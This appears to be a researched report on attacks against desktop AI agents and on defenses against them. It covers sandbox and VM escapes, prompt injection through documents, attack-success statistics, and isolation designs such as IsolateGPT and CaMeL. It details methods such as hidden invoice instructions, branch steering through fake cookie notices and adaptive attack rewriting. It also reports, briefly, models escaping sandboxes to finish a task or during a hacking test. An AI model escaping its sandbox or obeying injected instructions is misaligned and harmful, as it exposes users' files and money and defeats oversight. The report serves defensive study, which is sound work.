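Companies disagreed about how serious the problems were. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches, while Google downgraded the two findings about its product. The sandboxes' restrictions held, so strengthening them would not help. The remedy is to deny the agent write access to files that other programs trust, or to make those programs treat the agent's files as untrusted. The failures can still reasonably be called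 sandbox flaws, because users expect a sandbox to stop an agent from running code outside it.

In the invoice example, an agent that can't reach the internet might still write a script that the user's other software runs with full access. The script would then send the tax folder off the computer after the agent had finished, and the most suspicious entry in the agent's own records might be the creation of one file.

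### When untrusted input sets the boundary

CVE-2025-59532 was a flaw in how Codex decided where commands could change files. Codex should have used the folder where the user started the session, but it could instead accept a working folder that the model had chosen, even one outside the project, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) explains. The operating system then enforced the limit correctly, but for the wrong folder.

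The flaw affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. The advisory describes the bug rather than a particular attack, so it identifies no malicious document or victim. An attacker could have exploited the flaw through any text that could influence the model's choice of folder.

An attacker who had manipulated Codex could have used the flaw to change files and run commands outside the project, for example to overwrite a tax folder or plant a file for another program to run. The flaw added little to what Codex could read, since it could already read most of the computer by default. It also gave the attacker no direct way to send files out, because the block on network access still worked.

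OpenAI fixed the command-line version of Codex in release 0.39.0, which bases the sandbox's limit on where the user started the session. OpenCVE's *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and advises users of the code-editor extension to update the extension as well.

Claude Code had a similar weakness at an earlier stage. Programmers often download a stranger's project to inspect it, and Claude Code prompts them to confirm that they trust the folder before it starts work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran code before the user had agreed. In the clearest case, Claude Code read the project's settings file while starting up and could run a command specified there. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore such files until the user accepts the folder.

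In both products, the security rule was sound, but something untrusted could influence it before it was applied. These are conventional programming errors, and a patch can remove them completely, unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions in a document.

### The escape from Claude Cowork's virtual machine

A virtual machine gives stronger separation than a process sandbox, but only if it shares little with the real computer. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Cowork's virtual machine on the Mac shared far more than the folders the user had connected.

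The virtual machine could read and write the Mac's whole file system, though only the virtual machine's administrator account was supposed to have that access. A flaw in its copy of Linux let the agent become that administrator and reach any file the Mac's user could. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that these files included login keys for other computers and cloud services. The Mac displayed no permission prompt.

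Accomplish AI's researchers started the escape with a short message of their own. They used no malicious file or web page, so the demonstration does not establish that a prompt injection could have made Cowork take the same steps. The risk is plausible because PromptArmor had already shown that hidden text could make Cowork run commands. Anthropic also reports that its models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to finish a task, without any attacker involved.

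The finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Cowork two months earlier. Anthropic wrote that in the original design, the agent could see the chosen workspace and a settings folder, and "nothing else on the host is visible". Two of the virtual machine's six main protections were also meant to hold even if the agent gained full control inside it. Anthropic had since moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine, so the design may have changed, but users would have had no easy way to know that a single Linux flaw could now expose their whole disk.

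Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. According to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (2026), the Linux project had fixed the underlying flaw in mid-June, but a virtual machine is protected only once its maker installs the fix. The researchers also wanted Anthropic to share only the connected folders with the virtual machine, so that an agent that took over the whole machine still couldn't read anything else.

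Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. Its next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for most people. TechRadar and The Next Web reported that users who still ran it on their own Macs remained exposed unless they changed its settings. On Anthropic's individual paid plans, only tasks that users started on their device before 6 October 2026 still run locally.

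In the cloud version, each session runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. If the agent needs a file from the user's computer, it asks the Claude Desktop app, which provides access only to connected folders. An agent that escaped the sandbox would no longer have direct access to the user's disk. But any local file the agent opens is sent to Anthropic's servers for processing, which some users chose a desktop agent to avoid.

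Linking a cloud service to a desktop app also gives attackers a new way to reach the computer. On 4 November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* disclosed a flaw in Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. A malicious browser extension could use the flaw to run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other features, including Cowork sessions, have the same basic design. The attack requires the user to have a malicious extension already, so it provides little evidence about attacks that use documents to manipulate an agent.

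### Would a stricter allowlist have prevented each theft?

Allowing an agent to reach fewer addresses can prevent some thefts like the one from Cowork. In February 2026, a tester at Anthropic tricked a colleague by email into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the request came from the user, the model had no signal that it was suspicious. An allowlist without that address would have stopped every attempt.

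The table applies the same test to the other cases in which data left the user's control or could have done so.

| Route out | Would a stricter list of addresses have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, to an attacker's Anthropic account | Not without a redesign, because Cowork needed the address to reach its model |
| Copilot Cowork, through images in an email | No, because the user's mail viewer contacted the attacker, not the agent |
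| OpenClaw's weather skill, to an outside website | Yes, if the skill had run in a sandbox that enforced the list |
| OpenClaw's password-stealing malware | Only if the agent had started it inside such a sandbox |
| OpenClaw skills that sent cryptocurrency keys through Telegram | Only if the list left out Telegram, which some users may want their agent to use |

The claim is therefore false for both Cowork products, and whether it holds for OpenClaw depends on the setup. The other cases in this section do not test it, because the researchers showed that code ran or that files were accessible, but did not show data leaving over the network.

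The first row depends on how Anthropic built Cowork. In the original version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the machine needed to contact the model. Codex contacts its model from outside the sandbox, so the commands inside can stay offline. If Cowork had worked that way in January, Anthropic could have left its own address off the list and the upload would have failed.

Even a perfect list restricts only the traffic that is checked against it. Pluto Security points out that Cowork's network controls do not apply to its web search. Anthropic documents this gap, but it is easy to overlook. Administrators can turn search off. In the local version, MCP servers also run outside the virtual machine, so a mail tool on one of them could send data without going through the virtual machine's filter.

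Anthropic now checks the account as well as the address, which would have stopped the Cowork theft. Connecting a folder with only the files the task required would not have stopped it, because PromptArmor's user wanted an analysis of the confidential files. A narrow folder would protect the user with the invoice, because paying it does not require the tax folder.

### How common are these attacks?

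No one can calculate from a handful of disclosures how often desktop agents are attacked or how often the attacks succeed. Researchers choose well-known products, publish the attacks that worked, and seldom report how many attempts failed. Anthropic appears often here partly because its agents are popular and partly because it has published its own mistakes, so the number of cases doesn't show whether Claude is less safe than its rivals.

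The 500,000 Cowork users and 10,000 extension users in these reports had vulnerable software, and the 824 malicious OpenClaw skills were marketplace listings. None of these figures counts people who were harmed. Estimating the risk to an ordinary user would require knowing how many hostile documents agents encounter, how many they obey, and how many of those cases end in a loss.

A successful theft can be almost invisible, so a lack of known victims is not very reassuring. According to Anthropic, when a manipulated agent sends data out through a tool it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. Strong isolation can make detection even harder. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic's remedy is to provide event logs, but administrators collect these afterwards, so they do not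 allow live monitoring.

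## Controlled tests of manipulated agents

A disclosed attack shows that something can go wrong. Controlled tests repeat attacks many times and also count the failures, so they can give a rate. But a rate can describe two quite different things. A test of manipulation measures how often an agent follows a stranger's instruction. A test of containment measures what the agent can do after it has followed one. The risk to the user is roughly the product of the two:

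chance of harm = chance that the agent follows the instruction × chance that it can then cause the harm

A sandbox mainly reduces the second factor. To measure its effect, researchers have to run the same attacks with and without isolation. Most of the tests below use a sandbox only to keep the experiment away from real bank accounts and mailboxes, and they don't vary it between runs.

### How researchers decide that an attack worked

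Many later tests build on *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent works with a simulated bank, office, travel service and Slack workspace, and the attacker puts an instruction in something the agent reads during the task. One task, paying the bill in a text file, is almost the same as the invoice example. The software keeps a record of the simulated accounts, so it can check separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it followed the attacker's instruction.

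Controlled tests measure attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action, and task success, the share of ordinary tasks it completes. Task success matters because an agent that does nothing would also have an attack success rate of zero.

The definition of success can change the result a lot. *Render Before Reading* (2026) compares a strict rule, under which the agent must complete the attacker's goal with the right details, with a relaxed one that also counts attempts. A transfer to the attacker for the wrong amount would count only under the relaxed rule. The same paper reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent had often put off payments because details were missing. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act, since they might otherwise have mistaken its hesitation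 for resistance to the attack.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a screen. Unlike most real attackers, contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. In most scenarios they also had to get the agent to hide the action from the user in its final reply.

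The attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attempt. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures do not describe current models.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested whether older attack techniques still work. Its benchmark has 793 test runs built from 24 web tasks and 56 handwritten attack templates. None of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. But when Saban put hostile instructions into skills for coding agents, the same models followed them up to 100% of the time. A good score in browser tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat a malicious skill like those on OpenClaw's marketplace.

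Handwritten attacks may also be too easy to resist. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,187 injections from real websites that a deployed browser agent had visited. When replayed unchanged on 1,024 tasks, such injections succeeded between 0.49% and 4.00% of the time, depending on the agent. A program then rewrote each failed attack after examining what the agent had done. With up to 64 attempts per task, success rates rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%.

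The collection also confirms that agents encounter hostile text in everyday use. It can't show how often, because the researchers started from pages that already looked suspicious.

Chen and colleagues found that some models recognize an injection when asked to look for one but follow the same injection while working on a task. They also tested general-purpose models as filters, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven.

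*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker less help. The attack program received only the number of times each injection had succeeded, and had six rounds to improve it. This is realistic for invoice fraud, since a thief can count the payments that arrive. On the older GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was less specific. With no defense, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request gave every detail, 63.9% when the agent had to find details such as the payee in a file, and 87.5% when the user told it to do whatever a document said. Asking an agent to pay a named plumber $240 should therefore be safer than asking it to deal with the bills.

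### Why a small chance adds up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest rates in the competition.

| Independent attempts | At 0.5% per attempt | At 8.5% per attempt |
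|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Independence is a strong assumption. If an agent always resists a certain trick, repeating it a hundred times won't help. The competition offers a rough check. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scored scenarios, or some 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios. They did so in 13 (35%), so some scenarios were much harder than others.

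An attacker who learns from failures violates the assumption in the other direction, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Researchers therefore sometimes report the result of repeated attempts directly. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls this measure Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts works.

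A criminal can send the same malicious invoice to many people and needs only some of their agents to obey it. If 1,000 people receive it and each person's agent has a 0.5% chance of obeying, the expected number of victims is five, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

### Sandboxes that protect the testers

*EVOMAL* (2026) studies coding agents that write reusable skills for themselves and can pick up malicious code in the process. The researchers ran any harmful code in a sandbox with fake passwords and keys, and directed the stolen data to a server on the same machine. The sandbox kept the experiment safe but was not itself being tested, so the results can't show how much a sandbox would protect a user.

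*RedTeamCUA* (2025) similarly combines a simulated desktop with isolated copies of websites, so that an attack can start on a web page and end in the user's files without harming anyone. OS-Harm, a benchmark also from 2025, tests agents that operate a desktop. *Conartist* (2026) uses 24 attacks from *RedTeamCUA* and further tests on OpenClaw. It checks whether stolen data actually reached a receiver on the test machine.

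*LivePI* (2026) tested OpenClaw on a rented server instead of in a simulation, because simulations leave out much of what makes an agent risky, such as saved files, past conversations and real accounts. The setup included a live browser and test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram.

The table lists what changed between runs in the tests that report rates.

| Study | What the agent worked on | What the attacker could use | What the researchers varied |
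|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Simulated tools, code projects and web pages | The conversation and the exact target action | Models and attacks |
| Saban | Web tasks | Handwritten templates | Models, attacks and the agent's instructions |
| Chen and colleagues | Web pages, files and messages | A detailed review of each failed attempt | Models and attacks |
| Ma and colleagues | Simulated banking, chat, travel and other services | A count of successes | Models, attacks and ten defenses |

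Only Ma and colleagues varied what a manipulated agent could do, through the four of their ten defenses that restrict the agent's actions. The other rates were measured on agents that already had every tool the attacker needed. A sandbox that permits few actions could make the same 8.5% manipulation rate nearly harmless, but one that permits many might not reduce the harm at all.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that AI models escaped their sandbox in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities.

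### IsolateGPT: keeping apps apart

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) measured isolation directly in *IsolateGPT*, building two versions of an assistant that uses third-party apps. In the ordinary version, one model reads every app's instructions and data together, so a malicious email can make the model take files from an online drive.

In IsolateGPT, each app runs in its own process with its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central program called the hub receives the user's request and chooses the app. If the mail app needs a file from the drive, it can't contact the drive app directly. It must send the hub a request in a fixed format, and the hub asks the user before passing it on. Ordinary code handles these messages, so text in an email can't make the hub skip this step.

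The hub also makes its own plan from the user's request before any app reads outside content. If an app later asks for something that isn't in the plan, the hub adds a warning to the permission dialog.

Using GPT-4, Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks on both IsolateGPT and the ordinary version. In the ordinary version, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, always with a warning, and the rest never reached another app or the shared memory.

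The first percentage counts completed attacks, and the second counts questions to the user. Anywhere from none to 7.6% of the attacks could still succeed, depending on how often users click "allow". The experiment did not test what people click, and approval fatigue makes it doubtful that everyone would heed the warning.

The isolated version was just as capable. Both versions gave the right final answer on every task that used separate apps, and on 95% of tasks in which apps had to cooperate. But isolation took extra time, mostly because each app's model had to make its own plan:

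| Kind of request | Ordinary version | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| One app | 32 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Several apps | 30 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Several apps that cooperate | 25 seconds | 49 seconds |

The delay was under 30% for about three quarters of requests, and running the model cost 1.85 times as much. The researchers approved all permission requests automatically, so the timings leave out the time a real user would spend reading dialogs.

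IsolateGPT does not try to protect an app from manipulation by its own data. In the invoice example, it would help if a separate file app held the tax folder, because the hub would have to ask the user before the mail app could get it. It would not keep the folder from an app that held both the folder and the invoice. However, IsolateGPT also requires the user's consent before an app sends an email or makes a purchase.

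*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that sandboxes in general share that gap. Closing it requires a rule about the data as well as the program.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such a design, CaMeL, in 2025, building on Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but never the contents of files or web pages, and it writes a short program for the whole task in advance. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools.

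For the invoice, the planning model might write something like this simplified, invented program:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the payee and amount", invoice)
pay(bill.payee, bill.amount)
```

The hidden instruction in the PDF reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add a line that opens the tax folder, because the program was complete before the invoice was opened.

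But the hidden text might cause the quarantined model to return a thief's account as the payee. CaMeL's second protection is meant to stop such attacks. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and who may see it, which is information Hardy's compiler lacked. It then checks a policy before each tool call. One policy could block emails that would send private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it, and another could block payments to accounts the user has not approved.

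### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL on three of the simulated services. The attack figures are for their adapted injections.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
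| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

In the banking tasks, which are closest to the invoice, CaMeL stopped every attack on all five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted most attacks, so CaMeL prevented only about one more in a hundred, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 30 percentage points. Someone who mainly fears a determined attacker may still prefer CaMeL, because its limits don't depend on the model detecting a new kind of attack.

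Much of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, and can't plan at all for a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the actions are in the untrusted text.

CaMeL reduces task success less with more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks that an agent divides among four specialized agents. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

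### Where CaMeL has failed

The same researchers showed that several agents can each run CaMeL and still be insecure together. In their example, a user asks the agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, a second coordinates, and a third sends messages. An attacker has put an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

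The first two agents safely handle that text as data. But the coordinating agent includes it in its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore treats the attacker's words as a trusted instruction and adds the email to its program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the software reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. They ran 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and none with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, which they attribute partly to the benchmark's fixed attacks. Team member Ilia Shumailov also worked on the original CaMeL design, so the test isn't fully independent.

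Outside tests have been less favorable:

- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its policy checks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category got through on one model. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but task success collapsed.
- *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) used attacks that plant false data instead of commands. They succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defense, 25.0% with the two separate models and 23.1% with policies as well.

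The second result exposed a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a document, CaMeL's code could lose the label that marked the value as untrusted, so the policy let it through. Developers can fix that error, but it is harder to stop the quarantined model from misreading a cleverly formatted document, such as an invoice with a false payee.

These results are consistent if CaMeL is viewed as two defenses. The first, separating the models, is very good at preventing new actions. The second relies on policies to prevent permitted actions with the wrong details. Someone has to write these policies for each tool, and they may block legitimate work.

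### CaMeL on a desktop

The tests so far have mostly given the agent tools with clear names, such as "send email". An agent that operates a screen only clicks and types, and it is hard to write a policy that determines from a click's position whether it will cancel a payment or approve it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the Thunderbird mail client. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it has to write instructions for every situation it can predict, such as a browser already open or a cookie notice covering the page. A typical plan called tools about 41 times, compared with five in *AgentDojo*.

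The researchers say their system keeps up to 57% of the unprotected agent's performance. That figure covers 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, and counts a task as done if any of five attempts worked. A user can't safely let an agent try five times to pay a bill, and on a single attempt the protected agent completed 28% of the tasks. The system also processed 1.88 times as much text as the unprotected agent.

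Agents that follow a fixed plan are still vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can trick the agent into taking the wrong one of the steps already in the plan, but can't add new ones. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

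One extra check compared the screenshot with the page's code, and another looked for agreement between different models. The fake notice defeated the first check when the attacker controlled the advertisement's code. The second did not reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones and failed against advertisements with subtly altered pixels. It also increased the amount of text processed to 6.57 times the original.

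### Lighter restrictions

Some other designs let agents complete more tasks. Progent limits an agent to the tools that the user's request seems to need. ROPE checks whether a sensitive detail, such as a payee, can be traced to the user. Ma and colleagues tested both on GPT-4o-mini, first on the three services above and then on more open-ended tasks, such as shopping and managing code projects.

| Defense | Tasks completed, first set | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, open-ended set | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
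|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

Progent worked well until the tasks became less predictable, when the agent could do almost nothing. Developers face the same difficulty when they try to write a sandbox policy for a general-purpose agent. ROPE did much better, but Ma and three co-authors also helped design it, so an outside test would be valuable. ROPE's rule also fits the invoice case poorly, because a payee that appears only in the PDF can't be traced to anything the user wrote.

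*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys more ways to isolate agents. One, ceLLMate, checks a browser agent's requests to websites instead of its clicks, because any change to an account requires such a request. Foerster and colleagues think this suits browsers but would be difficult to extend to desktop programs, which have no equivalent single channel. Another design makes each action reversible. In its developers' own tests, it stopped every high-risk command and undid every change. It would restore an overwritten spreadsheet but could not take back a tax folder that a stranger had already received.

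### Tests of Windows, Apple and Android protections

None of the experiments above ran the same attacks with and without a platform owner's protections, such as Microsoft's agent workspace and execution containers, Apple's App Sandbox or Android's per-app sandbox. IsolateGPT used ordinary process isolation on Linux, so its results support the general idea of separating apps but can't be applied to any of these products.

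Several tests of manipulation do cover Android. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) places hostile content in Android apps through channels open to any outsider, using five delivery methods and covering seven kinds of harm. *Not an A11y* (2026) examines how the accessibility interface exposes agents to hostile text. In *MobileProbe* (2026), the attacker is an ordinary app developer or publisher with no special access to the phone and no view inside the agent. A malicious app can still draw a fake dialog in its own window, because Android doesn't restrict what apps display there.

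These attacks stay within Android's normal permissions, so the tests can help developers build agents that are harder to fool. A low attack success rate would not be evidence that Android limits what an agent can do once it has been fooled.

Researchers could test containment directly, without a language model, by replacing the agent with a simple script that always tries to follow the instructions in the malicious invoice. They would run the script under each platform's settings, with a fake tax folder and a test payment account, and record which files it opened, what data reached an outside server and whether any money moved. Repeating the run with the protection off would show how much the protection changed the results.
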